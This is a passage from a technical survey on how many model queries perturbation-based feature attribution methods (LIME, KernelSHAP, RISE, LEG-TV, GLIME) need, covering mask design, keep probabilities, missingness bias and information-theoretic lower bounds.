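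The experiment doesn't establish this, because we would expect the fitting method to fail in the same place. The text describes the fit as ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of squared weights (the figure's caption calls it Lasso). Least squares becomes unreliable when the number of weights approaches the number of queries, even if the outputs contain enough information to identify the support. The location of the collapse also fits this explanation, because an information limit would move with the noise level and the size of the support, whereas the two reference lines depend only on T.

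An information limit at d = 300 also looks doubtful given the entropy of the support. If the face covered 5% of the image, identifying its 15 segments among the 300 would take 83 bits, or 0.28 bits per query. By the Gaussian formula for information per query, the answers could supply that much unless the noise had more than twice the variance of the signal. Exact recovery could still fail at lower noise, because a segment that contains only a sliver of the face has a tiny weight. But the experiment measured a correlation, which such segments hardly affect.

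The 10,000-pixel example is more likely to show a real limit. If 500 pixels matter and any set of 500 is possible, each of the 800 queries must provide 3.6 bits, which requires a signal variance about 140 times that of the noise. If the explainer can assume that the 500 pixels form a rectangle, the same bound requires only 0.03 bits per query. Finding the pixels is therefore "impossible" only for an explainer that assumes nothing about which pixels belong together.

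Karakaya and Ercetin ran a further sweep over the same image, using a Lasso fit and estimating the information in the answers by simulation. They report that the correlation fell sharply once the support entropy exceeded this estimate. This evidence is more direct, but the estimate, like their earlier benchmark, also counts information about the sizes of the weights.

### Trained networks near the same boundary

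Pihlgren and Främling's results show how much a failure near d = T can depend on the method of calculating scores. They explained the predictions of three trained image classifiers on 1,000 images, dividing each image into about 49 segments and testing several ways of turning the outputs into scores. They evaluated each explanation by hiding pixels from least to most influential, then starting again in the reverse order, and subtracting the model's average confidence in the second sequence from its average in the first. A larger difference means a better explanation.

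With 50 random masks, the least-squares versions of LIME and KernelSHAP both scored 6.8%, while RISE, which uses simple averages, scored 16.0%. The outputs therefore contained information about the important regions that least squares failed to extract. The regressions had to fit 50 parameters, a constant and 49 weights, to 50 outputs. With 400 masks, LIME scored 24.1%, KernelSHAP 22.3% and RISE 22.9%. This measure rewards a good ranking of pixels and doesn't test exact support recovery, so it can't be used to find the information limit.

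Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, varied how finely they divided the input to a ResNet-50 trained to sort scanned documents into 16 categories. Each explanation was an unpenalized linear fit using between 100 and 8,000 masks, with more weight on masks that hid less of the page. For one family of divisions, they drew a box around each piece of text and cut the rest of the page into a grid. They repeated each explanation with new random masks and calculated the rank correlation between the scores. As the grid became finer, from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Coarser divisions also became stable with fewer masks.

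Part of this fall may come from using rank correlation as the measure. A rank correlation over all features includes the irrelevant ones, whose order is arbitrary when their true weights are zero. Suppose an explainer of the ferry article always put the five driving sentences at the top, in the same order, and ranked the other 95 at random. It would find the support perfectly, but the average rank correlation between two runs would be only 0.14. Telnoff and colleagues also found that revealing the highest-scoring regions first restored the model's confidence more slowly with the finer grids, which suggests that the scores did get worse. They used a form of least squares throughout, so the results show that a fine division hurts that method but not that it would hurt every method.

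### What coarse features lose

A coarse division saves queries but gives a less precise answer. In the ferry article, the five driving sentences fall in five different paragraphs. An explainer that masks whole paragraphs has only 14 bits to resolve, but its answer contains 25 sentences, 20 of them irrelevant. *Tokengeist* (2026), a system for tracing an AI agent's statements back through a conversation, similarly returns whole conversation turns, and its score for locating the exact words is consistently the lowest of its four measures. Most versions of the system use the model's attention weights instead of masks, but the loss comes from the size of the units.

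Coarse features can also hide an effect entirely. Under the additive model, the weight of a paragraph is the sum of the weights of its sentences. If sentence 13 lowered the log-odds by 3, it would cancel sentence 12, which raises them by 3. A paragraph containing both would have zero weight and look irrelevant.

Telnoff and colleagues found a case where the choice of segments hid a fault in the model. Many documents in their dataset carry identification codes that reveal the category, and classifiers learn to rely on these codes instead of the content. In a sample of 60 documents, explanations based on text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. For those 15 documents, explanations based on SLIC segments put the code among the top five regions in only five. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39.

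They attribute this to segments that mix the small code with the background, which dilutes its importance. Under the additive model, though, a segment that mixes a relevant feature with irrelevant ones has the same weight as the relevant feature alone, so dilution alone wouldn't lower its rank. Other causes could include a code split across several segments, background with an opposite effect, or errors in the fit. The comparison also favours the text boxes because it started from documents where they had ranked the code first.

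Where the boundaries fall can matter even when the number of features stays the same. With about 49 segments per image, Pihlgren and Främling's LIME explanations averaged a score of 15.0% with a square grid and 17.4% with SLIC, which follows the edges of objects. For documents, Telnoff and colleagues found SLIC less reliable than text boxes, so the best division depends on the kind of input.

Simple divisions seem to work well for time series. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments, using five datasets and four classifiers. Segments of equal length usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods, partly because those methods often produced similar segments. The paper also concludes that the number of segments matters more than how they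 are placed. When the segments had very different lengths, dividing each segment's score by its length improved the explanations. Without this correction, every time point in a long segment receives the segment's full score, even if only a short part of the segment matters.

An explainer can also start with large segments and split only the important ones. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) does this with segments from an image model that recognizes objects and their parts. Such a search can miss a small decisive detail if the detail's effect doesn't show in the scores of the large segments. In the paper's setup, segments under 500 pixels never get their own score, because the method merges them into neighbouring ones.

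### Keeping the pixels

The alternative to coarse segments is to give every pixel its own score and assume that neighbouring pixels usually have similar scores. The method then has to find the boundaries between regions, which the explainer would otherwise choose in advance. *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* (Luo, Barut and Jin, 2021) develops one such method, LEG-TV.

LEG-TV perturbs the image and doesn't mask it. It adds a small amount of random noise z to the original image x₀, so every pixel changes slightly and none is replaced by a baseline. The quantity it estimates, the *linearly estimated gradient* (LEG), is the list of scores g that minimizes the average of

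[f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀) − g·z]²

where f is the model's output. These scores form the best linear prediction of how the output responds to the noise. If the noise averages zero and has covariance matrix Σ, the solution is

g = Σ⁻¹ × average of [f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀)] z.

The simplest estimate replaces this average with the average over T model runs. Its error is of order √(d/T), so T must grow in proportion to d for the error to stay the same. To reduce the number of runs, LEG-TV uses *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences in score between horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. A score map made of a few flat regions has low total variation because only the boundaries contribute.

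LEG-TV then works as follows:

1. Draw T noisy versions of the image and run the model on each.
2. Multiply each change in output by the noise that produced it, and average the results.
3. Find all score maps that would produce nearly the same average, within a tolerance L.
4. Choose the one with the lowest total variation.

Steps 3 and 4 form a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. Luo and colleagues solved it for a 28 × 28 grid in less than three seconds.

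Their main theorem limits the total squared error of the scores, apart from a constant shift that affects all pixels equally. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error is at most

(1/κ) · (C_p/C_d) · √(s log(d/ε)/T)

where s is the number of neighbouring pairs with different scores. The constant κ depends on how clearly the noise reveals such differences, while C_p and C_d depend only on the grid. Since C_p grows as the fourth root of d, Luo and colleagues conclude that, ignoring logarithms, about s√d model runs are enough.

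This saving is smaller than it first appears. In a 100 × 100 image, a relevant rectangle of 20 × 25 pixels has a perimeter of 90, so s√d is 9,000, compared with 10,000 pixels. Dividing the same region more finely increases its perimeter in proportion to √d, so s√d grows in proportion to d, as the simple estimate does. The conclusion also treats C_d as a constant, but on a large square grid it is about π/√d. Including it raises the order of the bound to s·d^1.5. These are upper limits, so the method may need far fewer runs.

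Luo and colleagues also propose using correlated Gaussian noise, whereas most perturbation methods change each pixel independently. They design the noise so that every pattern of differences between neighbours is equally easy to detect. In their formula, the noise in adjacent interior pixels has a correlation of about −1/4, and the noise in other pairs is almost uncorrelated. The negative correlation produces sharp contrasts, which help to locate boundaries. For the same amount of noise per pixel, this choice at most doubles κ compared with independent noise, so it reduces the number of runs the theorem requires by at most a factor of four. It also changes the quantity being estimated, because the LEG depends on the noise.

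They explained the predictions of VGG-19, an image classifier, on 500 photographs, giving each black-box method 6,000 model runs. They then hid the highest-scoring pixels first and measured what percentage of the image they had to hide before the predicted class changed, with a lower percentage being better.

| Replacement for hidden pixels | LEG | LEG-TV | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
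| Original value shifted by 100 | 16.3% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 26.9% |
| Black | 6.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Mean colour | 11.8% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 16.1% |
| Random values | 6.9% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

LEG-TV did better than LIME in all four rows, but KernelSHAP did better than LEG-TV in two of them. LEG and LEG-TV differed by about one standard error at most, so the total-variation penalty made little difference to this measure. The penalty should help most when there are fewer model runs than features, but this comparison didn't include that case. LEG and LEG-TV used patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which makes 784 features for an image of 224 × 224, and had more than seven model runs per feature.

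The theorem also doesn't apply directly to masking, because it assumes noise that averages to zero around the original image, while a mask can only remove content. A pixel's score under small noise can differ greatly from the effect of hiding it, for instance when the model is so confident that small changes barely affect its output. A masking method could use the same total-variation penalty, but it would need its own analysis of how many queries are enough.

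## Which features to hide in each query

The simplest way to choose which features each mask hides is to keep each feature independently with probability p, the *keep probability*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw ContextCite's masks uniformly from all possible subsets of sentences, which is equivalent to setting p = 0.5. LIME also uses p = 0.5 for images by default (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*).

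### The best keep probability for an additive model

Under the additive model, a feature of weight w adds w to the output when the mask shows it and nothing when the mask hides it. Its average contribution is pw and its average squared contribution is pw², so its variance is

pw² − (pw)² = p(1 − p)w².

The coin tosses are independent, so the output's variance is the sum of the variances from each feature. In the running example the squared weights sum to 19, which gives the output a variance of 4.75 at p = 0.5 and 1.71 at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1.

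With constant noise, a larger variance lets each answer carry more information. Since p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5, an explainer that relies on the additive model should show half the features. Moving p away from 0.5 increases the number of queries needed, moderately at first. Earlier, Fano's inequality gave a minimum of 35 queries for locating sentence 90 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At p = 0.9, the same calculation gives a minimum of 90 queries.

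Setting p = 0.5 is also best without noise, because it makes the columns of the mask table differ as often as possible. Two features are both hidden or both kept in a query with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.82 at p = 0.9. After 14 queries in the running example, an average of 0.03 pairs of one driving and one irrelevant sentence still have matching columns at p = 0.5, compared with about 30 at p = 0.9.

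### When features combine or repeat each other

Suppose the model gives its original answer only if all five driving sentences are visible, perhaps because each supplies one step of an argument. If a random mask leaves each sentence visible with probability p, it shows all five with probability p⁵, which is 3% at p = 0.5 and 59% at p = 0.9. Now suppose the five sentences all state the same fact, so the answer changes only when all five are hidden. The probability of that is (1 − p)⁵, which is 3% at p = 0.5 and 0.001% at p = 0.9.

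| Keep probability | p(1 − p) | All five shown | All five hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.001% | 59% |
| 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.004% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.87 | 0.11 | 50% | 0.004% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 59% | 0.001% |

When each sentence is kept with probability p = 0.5, there is a 36% chance that none of 32 queries includes all five sentences. Every output is then the same, so no recovery method can identify the five. The answer to a query is "no" 97% of the time and carries only 0.2 bits of information on average, so identifying five sentences out of 100 takes at least 131 queries. At p = 0.87, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the minimum falls to 27.

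When the output requires all k features together, finding them is a form of group testing, as it is when the features are copies and any one is enough. The difference is that the explainer tests whether the sentences it hides include at least one required step, rather than whether the sentences it keeps include at least one copy. A test is most informative when half the results are positive, which means keeping each sentence with probability p = 1 − 2^(−1/k) for copies and p = 2^(−1/k) for a joint requirement.

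Another reason to avoid p = 0.5 when fitting an additive model is that it gives small weights to features that work jointly. Showing one of the k sentences changes the answer only if the other k − 1 are visible, so its best-fitting weight is p^(k−1), or 1/16 for five sentences at p = 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui observed this effect with a model that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a particular shape is lit in an image of a handwritten digit. When the shape was spread over m segments, LIME with 1,000 masks gave each segment a weight of about 1/2^(m−1).

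Multiplying the squared weight by p(1 − p) gives the variance that the explainer can attribute to one sentence, (1 − p)p^(2k−1). This variance is largest at p = 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.9 for five sentences. There it is about 40 times as large as at p = 0.5, so if constant noise dominates, the explainer needs roughly 1/40 as many queries. For five copies, the best value of p is 0.1.

We rarely know in advance how the features combine, but we can hedge by dividing the queries equally among p = 0.13, 0.5 and 0.87. Even if only one of these values suits the model, this takes at most three times as many queries as using that value alone. The drawback is that some masks hide 87% of the input, and many models respond badly to those.

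### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on whole photographs has probably never seen one covered in black squares, so the squares themselves may affect its output. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion *missingness bias*. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs and compared two classifiers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and needs a complete grid of pixels, so they painted the patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a collection of patches, so they could leave the removed patches out of its input.

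Blacking out a random half of each image shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its predictions had little to do with the content. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so the loss of evidence can't be the main cause. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out reduced the problem, which suggests that the cause was the model's unfamiliarity with such images.

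The distortion also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different baseline colours, and the top features for different colours agreed little more than random choices would. They then hid the top-ranked patches. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from its own LIME explanation, from a different network or from chance. ViT-S's predictions changed fastest when the patches were ranked by its own LIME explanation. Its explanations were necessarily the same for every colour, since leaving a patch out involves no colour.

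Newer evidence extends the problem beyond convolutional networks and images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested a vision transformer on medical images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions, and decision-tree models on patient records. They replaced image patches with black, words with a placeholder string, and table entries with averages. In brain scans, blacking out patches pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. They report that the bias depends strongly on the fraction of the input missing.

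They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Even a faultless model can have a positive score, because a mask that hides the tumour should make it predict "healthy" more often. A model that swaps its answers at random between two equally common classes would score zero, even though its individual predictions change.

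Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, adjusts the model's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. It fits a linear transformation to the class scores for masked inputs so that they predict the class the model chose for the intact input. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate transformation for each masking rate. MCal needs only the output scores, so it can be used with a black-box explainer, and it improved LIME and SHAP explanations on the brain scans. However, fitting it takes extra model runs on other inputs, and the explanation describes the corrected model rather than the original.

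More realistic replacements are another remedy. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish a fixed baseline from two kinds of random replacement. The *marginal* approach draws hidden values from the data without regard to the visible features, while the *conditional* approach draws values that are plausible given the visible features. They also prove a bound that shows what is at stake. If two models differ by at most ε on some set of inputs, and a masked input falls in that set with probability Q, then their average outputs for that mask differ by at most

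εQ + 2B(1 − Q)

where B is the largest size an output can have. Taking the set to be realistic inputs, two models that behave identically in normal use can still receive very different explanations if Q is small. Conditional replacement keeps Q at 1 but requires a second model to generate the replacements. Averaging over ten replacements per mask also takes ten queries. An explainer can instead draw one replacement per mask and accept the variation between replacements as extra noise.

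When misfit and noise vary with the masking rate, the quantity to maximize is no longer p(1 − p) but

p(1 − p) / σ²(p)

where σ²(p) is the combined variance of misfit and noise at keep probability p. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 cuts the numerator to 36% of its value. It therefore saves queries if it cuts the misfit and noise to less than 36% of theirs. This formula treats misfit as random, and a systematic shift, such as the one towards "healthy", can bias the weights however many queries the explainer runs.

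### Showing or hiding very few features

An explainer might hide only one sentence in 100 per query to be cautious, or show only one in 100 to study each sentence by itself. In the additive model, p(1 − p) = 0.0099 for both choices, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 786 queries to locate sentence 90, instead of 35.

Wang and colleagues studied a related question for measurements that multiply most features by zero and the rest by random Gaussian numbers. Let γ be the fraction of non-zero multipliers. They enlarged the non-zero multipliers as γ fell, so that the average strength of the signal stayed the same. Any remaining cost therefore comes from the sparsity itself, and it depends on γk, the average number of relevant features that a measurement includes:

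- If γk grows without limit, their lower bound on the number of measurements has the same order as for dense measurements.
- If γk stays constant, the bound is in transition between the two extremes.
- If γk shrinks towards zero quickly enough, the bound rises steeply. With weights of order 1/√k, it grows as log(d − k) / (γ log(1/γ)).

In the third case, most measurements include no relevant feature and return only noise. With five relevant features and γ = 0.01, this happens 95% of the time. For weights equal to the noise level and d = 100, the formulas give at least 49 measurements at γ = 0.01 and 20 for dense measurements.

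These are lower bounds, so the first case doesn't prove that sparse measurements work as well as dense ones. The bounds also understate how many masked queries are needed, because an explainer can't enlarge a sentence's effect to compensate for showing it rarely. This is why the increase is much larger, from 35 to 786, in the calculation for sentence 90.

### Balanced and structured masks

When independent coin tosses decide which sentences to show, one mask may show 40 sentences and the next 60, and two sentences may happen to appear together more often than apart. A designed set of masks can remove these imbalances. LEG-TV's correlated noise was similarly designed to make differences between neighbouring pixels easy to detect.

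The classic construction uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. For the running example, the explainer can take a Hadamard matrix with 104 rows, drop the constant column, and assign one of the remaining columns to each of the 100 sentences. Each row is then a mask, with +1 meaning "show" and −1 meaning "hide". Every sentence is shown in exactly 52 of the 104 masks, and every pair is shown together in exactly 26.

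Least squares then estimates each weight with a standard error of 2σ/√104, or about 0.2σ. Hiding one sentence at a time takes 101 queries and compares two noisy outputs for each sentence, so its standard error is √2·σ, or about 1.4σ. To match the precision of the balanced masks, it would need to run each query about 52 times. Coin-toss masks would also do much worse than balanced masks, because with 101 unknowns and only 104 outputs, chance correlations between columns make least squares unstable.

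Full balance is possible only when there are more queries than features. With 40 masks, at most 39 balanced columns can be uncorrelated with each other, so some of the 100 sentences must have correlated columns. A designer can still keep the largest correlations small, but the explainer has to rely on the assumption that few sentences matter.

Regular designs can also produce a convincing false result when the fitted model doesn't match how the output depends on the features. Suppose the output is 1 if sentences A and B are both visible, and sentence C has no effect. A balanced design for three features needs only four masks.

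| A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | shown | 1 |
| shown | hidden | hidden | 0 |
| hidden | shown | hidden | 0 |
| hidden | hidden | shown | 0 |

The additive fit gives A, B and C a weight of 0.5 each. In these masks, C is visible exactly when A and B are both visible or both hidden, so the joint effect of A and B looks like an effect of C. Repeating the four masks would never correct the error, but adding the mirror image of each one completes the set of all eight masks and brings C's weight to zero. Independent random masks don't tie C's visibility to that of A and B, so C's estimated weight tends to zero as the number of queries grows.

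Hiding the same number of sentences in every query is a weaker form of balance that helps against missingness bias. Suppose each hidden sentence lowers the log-odds by 0.05, whatever it contains, because the text becomes more fragmentary. With coin-toss masks, all 100 sentences then get an extra weight of 0.05, so the support is no longer small. If every mask hides exactly 50 sentences, the total effect is always −2.5 and becomes part of the constant term.

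Showing the same number of sentences in every query barely weakens the signal, since the variance in the running example falls only from 4.75 to 4.59. However, it makes the weights ambiguous, because adding the same amount to every weight and adjusting the constant produces the same outputs. Assuming that most weights are zero resolves this ambiguity.

### Optimal design

*Optimal design of experiments* is the general statistical problem of choosing a fixed number of measurements to make the estimates as precise as possible. The most common criterion, D-optimality, minimizes the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, and therefore the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. For an additive model with constant noise, the Hadamard masks are already D-optimal.

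Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, apply this criterion to the version of LIME for tables of numbers. That version changes each number by random amounts, runs the model on the altered rows, and fits a linear model that gives less weight to distant rows. Many rows are so distant that their weight is close to zero, which wastes the model runs. Green LIME works in four steps:

1. Before running the model, search a grid of possible inputs for the few points that make the design nearly D-optimal.
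2. Divide the budget among these points.
3. Add a little random noise to each copy of a point, because a deterministic model would return the same output every time.
4. Include the original input.

Stadler and colleagues tested this on a polynomial with a single input variable. They explained it at 11 places, running each method 100 times with samples of 10 points. On average, Green LIME approximated the curve better than ordinary LIME at almost every place. However, they tuned the neighbourhood widths by running LIME repeatedly, which could take more queries than Green LIME saves.

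An example with one continuous variable is weak evidence of how many queries a 100-feature mask design would save. D-optimality also assumes that the error from approximating a curve with a straight line is negligible. In one dimension, for two points at equal distances u on either side of the input, the distance weights cancel and the criterion reduces to 1/u², which favours points as far away as possible. For masks, a criterion based only on noise similarly favours hiding half the input, even if the model behaves strangely on inputs with that much hidden.

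### Weighting masks after drawing them

LIME is meant to explain the model's behaviour near the original input, yet its masks hide about half the features. It tries to reconcile the two by giving more influence in the regression to masks that hide less. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, argue that these weights can ruin the explanation. In their version, a mask that hides s features has the weight

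exp(−s/σ²)

where σ is now the *width* of the neighbourhood rather than the noise level, and has a default value of 0.25 for images. With 20 features, a mask that hides ten of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a mask that hides one feature has a weight of only 10⁻⁷, and just one random mask in 50,000 hides fewer than two.

LIME's default regression also includes a ridge penalty, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. With d features, the average weight of a random mask is about 2^(−d), so the weights of 1,000 masks over 20 features add up to about 0.001, compared with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore keeps the explanation close to zero whatever the model does. LIME would need about a million masks for the total weight to equal the penalty. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, removing the penalty helps only a little, because a regression with almost no effective data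 is unstable anyway.

Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the way it draws the masks. Since exp(−s/σ²) is a product with one factor for each hidden feature, drawing uniform masks and weighting them is equivalent, on average, to showing each feature independently with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and weighting all masks equally. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, had already proved that such an equivalent distribution exists. They had also shown LIME returning only zeros for a table of wine measurements when the width was small. Their own method fades features partially instead of hiding them completely, which rules out its use on text.

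Tan and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of masks for estimating the coefficients to within ε is of order

- ε⁻² d⁹ 2^(8d) e^(8/σ²) log(4d/δ) for LIME
- ε⁻² d⁵ e^(4/σ²) log(4d/δ) for GLIME-Binomial

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. Strictly, the bounds show only that these numbers suffice, and comparing two sufficient numbers doesn't establish how many either method needs. Both are also far too large to use as budgets. With 20 features and σ = 0.25, the second exceeds 10³⁴ before the factors for ε and δ.

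The main experiments compared LIME and GLIME explanations of an image classifier's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs. With 2,048 samples and widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's linear model explained almost none of the variation in the outputs, while the GLIME variants fitted better. Ten people also rated how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, giving LIME 2.96 out of 5 and GLIME 3.37. Such ratings measure plausibility and don't test whether an explanation reflects the model.

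According to the formula for p, features are almost never hidden at small widths, which is a problem for the results there. At σ = 0.25, GLIME-Binomial shows each feature with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), or about 0.9999999. The next table applies the formula to 100 sentences and gives the Fano minimum for locating sentence 90.

| Width σ | Keep probability | Average number hidden | Minimum queries |
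|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.00001 | 69 million |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 1.8 | 443 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 27 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 49 | 35 |

At the default width, only about one mask in 89,000 hides anything. For an image with 40 segments, all 2,048 samples would be the intact image more than 99% of the time. A fit to identical samples gives the same result under every random seed, so although results agree most between seeds at this width, that doesn't necessarily mean the method has found the important features. Moving the weights into the sampler keeps the penalty from dominating, but it gives no information about features that the masks never hide.

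The vanishing weights themselves depend on how LIME measures the distance between a mask and the original. Tan and colleagues explicitly chose the Euclidean distance, √s, which they describe as the recommended setting for images. Garreau and Mardaoui instead give LIME's default as the cosine distance, 1 − √(1 − s/d), with the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2 × 0.25²)).

A width of 0.25 is moderate for a distance that never exceeds 1. It gives a half-masked image a weight of 0.50 and a completely masked one a weight of 0.0003. The same width is tiny for Euclidean distance, which reaches 10 with 100 features. With Euclidean distance, a half-masked input of 100 features would need a width of about 8.5 to have a weight of 0.50.

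With the cosine distance, 1,000 masks have a total weight of about 500, so the penalty of 1 has little effect. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore leave it out and prove a bound for LIME that grows as d⁷, with no exponential term in d. The bound still contains the factor e^(4/0.25²), about 6 × 10²⁷, so it is no more useful as a query budget.

LIME's cosine weights are so even that they hardly make the explanation local. With 100 features, most masks hide between 40 and 60 of them, and the weights of these masks range only from 0.67 to 0.34. A weighted sample is then about as informative as an equally weighted sample 97% of its size, drawn with a keep probability of about 0.51. With its default settings, LIME therefore mainly describes how the model responds to half-masked images, the condition in which ResNet-50 predicted mazes and crossword puzzles. Describing the model's behaviour closer to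 the original input requires raising the keep probability p itself, which has the drawback of making p(1 − p) smaller.

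## Scoring every feature: RISE and KernelSHAP

An explainer has to turn the outputs of its queries into scores. RISE does this by averaging, and KernelSHAP by fitting a regression. Both score all d features without assuming that only a few matter, but the number of queries they need grows at very different rates as d increases.

### Averaging the outputs

To estimate the model's average output over the masks that show a feature, *RISE* uses a formula equivalent to

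score(i) = (1/pT) × sum over queries t of y(t) · zᵢ(t)

where y(t) is the output of query t, and zᵢ(t) is 1 if that query showed feature i and 0 if it hid it. The sum therefore adds up the outputs of the queries that showed the feature, and pT is the expected number of such queries.

Suppose the additive model holds and each mask shows each feature independently with probability p. When feature i is visible it contributes its full weight wᵢ, while every other feature contributes p times its weight on average. The expected score is then

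w₀ + wᵢ + p × (sum of the other weights) = μ + (1 − p)wᵢ

where μ is the average output over all masks. In the running example with p = 0.5, μ is −0.5. Sentence 12 has an expected score of 1, sentences 31 and 47 have 0.5, sentences 68 and 90 have 0, and the 95 irrelevant sentences have −0.5. A sentence with a negative weight would score below the irrelevant ones, so finding the whole support can require looking at both ends of the ranking.

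A similar identity holds for any model. With independent masks, a feature's expected score is μ plus (1 − p) times the difference between the average output with the feature shown and the average output with it hidden. As T grows, the feature's weight in an ordinary least squares regression on the same masks approaches that same difference. RISE and unpenalized regression on these masks therefore converge to the same ranking and differ only in how quickly they reach it.

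Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, who introduced RISE in 2018, made each mask by drawing a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarging it to slightly more than the size of the image with smooth transitions between cells, and cropping it at a random position. They did this because masking pixels independently can make a model's output change erratically, and because a smaller set of possible masks needs fewer samples. Through experiments, they settled on 4,000 masks to explain the image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

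Smooth masks show neighbouring pixels together, so RISE cannot fully separate their effects. Under the additive model, a pixel's expected score becomes μ plus a sum over all pixels' weights. Each weight is multiplied by the covariance between its pixel's mask value and the scored pixel's mask value, then divided by the average mask value, so the map is a blurred version of the true weights.

On ImageNet, RISE did better than LIME in both of the paper's automatic tests. For ResNet-50, the area under the curve as the highest-scoring pixels were removed was 0.108 for RISE and 0.122 for LIME, where lower is better. But LIME had only 1,000 samples per image, so the comparison doesn't show which method uses queries more efficiently. Petsiuk and colleagues also reported that RISE's maps were sometimes noisy because of the random sampling.

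### How many queries a ranking takes

The noise in these maps has three sources. Under the additive model, the variance of a RISE score is

(1/pT) × [σ² + p(1 − p) × (sum of the other squared weights) + (1 − p)m²]

where σ² is the variance of the noise in each output and m is the expected score itself. The middle term appears because the other features vary from mask to mask, and an average treats their effects as noise. The last term comes from the offset of the outputs. RISE divides by the expected number of masks that show a feature, so a feature that happens to appear more often than expected collects extra copies of the offset.

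*Centring*, which means subtracting the average output from every output before scoring, removes most of the offset's effect. In the running example with σ = 1, centred scoring needs about 540 queries for a 95% chance of ranking every driving sentence above every irrelevant one. This estimate uses a normal approximation and adds up the chance of error over all pairs. Uncentred scoring needs only slightly more, about 570, because the average log-odds happen to be close to zero. If every output were 5 higher, it would need about 2,500, while the number for centred scoring would not change.

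For k features of equal weight w, with p = 0.5 and centred outputs, a sufficient number of queries is approximately

T = (4k + 16σ²/w²) × ln(k(d − k)/ε)

where ε is the permitted chance of any ranking error. With weights that are not small compared with the noise, this is of order k log d. The logarithm comes from the number of pairs that could be ranked wrongly, and the factor k from the other relevant features, each of which adds to the variance.

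Centring usually reduces the number of queries by only a constant factor, but it can reduce it by more. If the output is zero when everything is hidden, the average output is kw/2. The square of this average is k times the variance that the features contribute, so the uncentred method needs on the order of k² log d queries. The original RISE method doesn't centre the class probabilities it uses, which are often close to zero for a blank image.

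Statisticians call this approach *marginal regression* because it relates the output to one feature at a time. It finds the relevant features when each has a stronger overall association with the output than any irrelevant one. Independent masks guarantee this for an additive model, given enough queries, but correlated masks can shift some of a relevant feature's weight to its neighbours.

The method also wastes information. Even without noise, it needs about 450 queries in the running example, because the driving sentences obscure one another's effects. A regression accounts for all the sentences at once, so it can remove this source of error.

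### Least squares and its minimum of about d queries

KernelSHAP relies on a classical result that makes the Shapley values the solution of a regression over all masks. Let y(z) be the output for mask z and s the number of features it shows. The Shapley values φ₁, …, φ_d minimize

sum over masks z of q(s) × [y(z) − y(none) − (φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d)]²

with

q(s) = 1 / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

subject to the condition that the values add up to y(all) − y(none), the difference between the outputs for the full input and the fully hidden one. The sum covers every mask except those two. Under the additive model, the Shapley values are simply the weights.

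The full regression uses 2^d − 2 masks, so KernelSHAP samples some of them with probability proportional to q and fits the regression to those. There are C(d, s) masks of size s, so the probability of drawing that size is proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), which favours masks that show or hide nearly everything. With 100 sentences, about 10% of the masks show one sentence, another 10% hide one sentence, and only 0.4% show exactly 50.

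The full and empty inputs take two queries, and the condition on the sum then leaves d − 1 unknown scores. Each further query gives one equation, so a unique solution needs at least d + 1 queries in total, or 101 in the running example. With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores fit the outputs equally well.

Every method needs at least this many queries if the weights can be any real numbers. With fewer, some change to the weights leaves every output the same, even if the explainer chooses its masks adaptively. Accepting approximate weights doesn't help much either. If the weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution and the constant is known, T noise-free queries leave at least a fraction 1 − T/d of the weights' total variance unresolved. For example, 50 queries for 100 features leave at least half of it unresolved.

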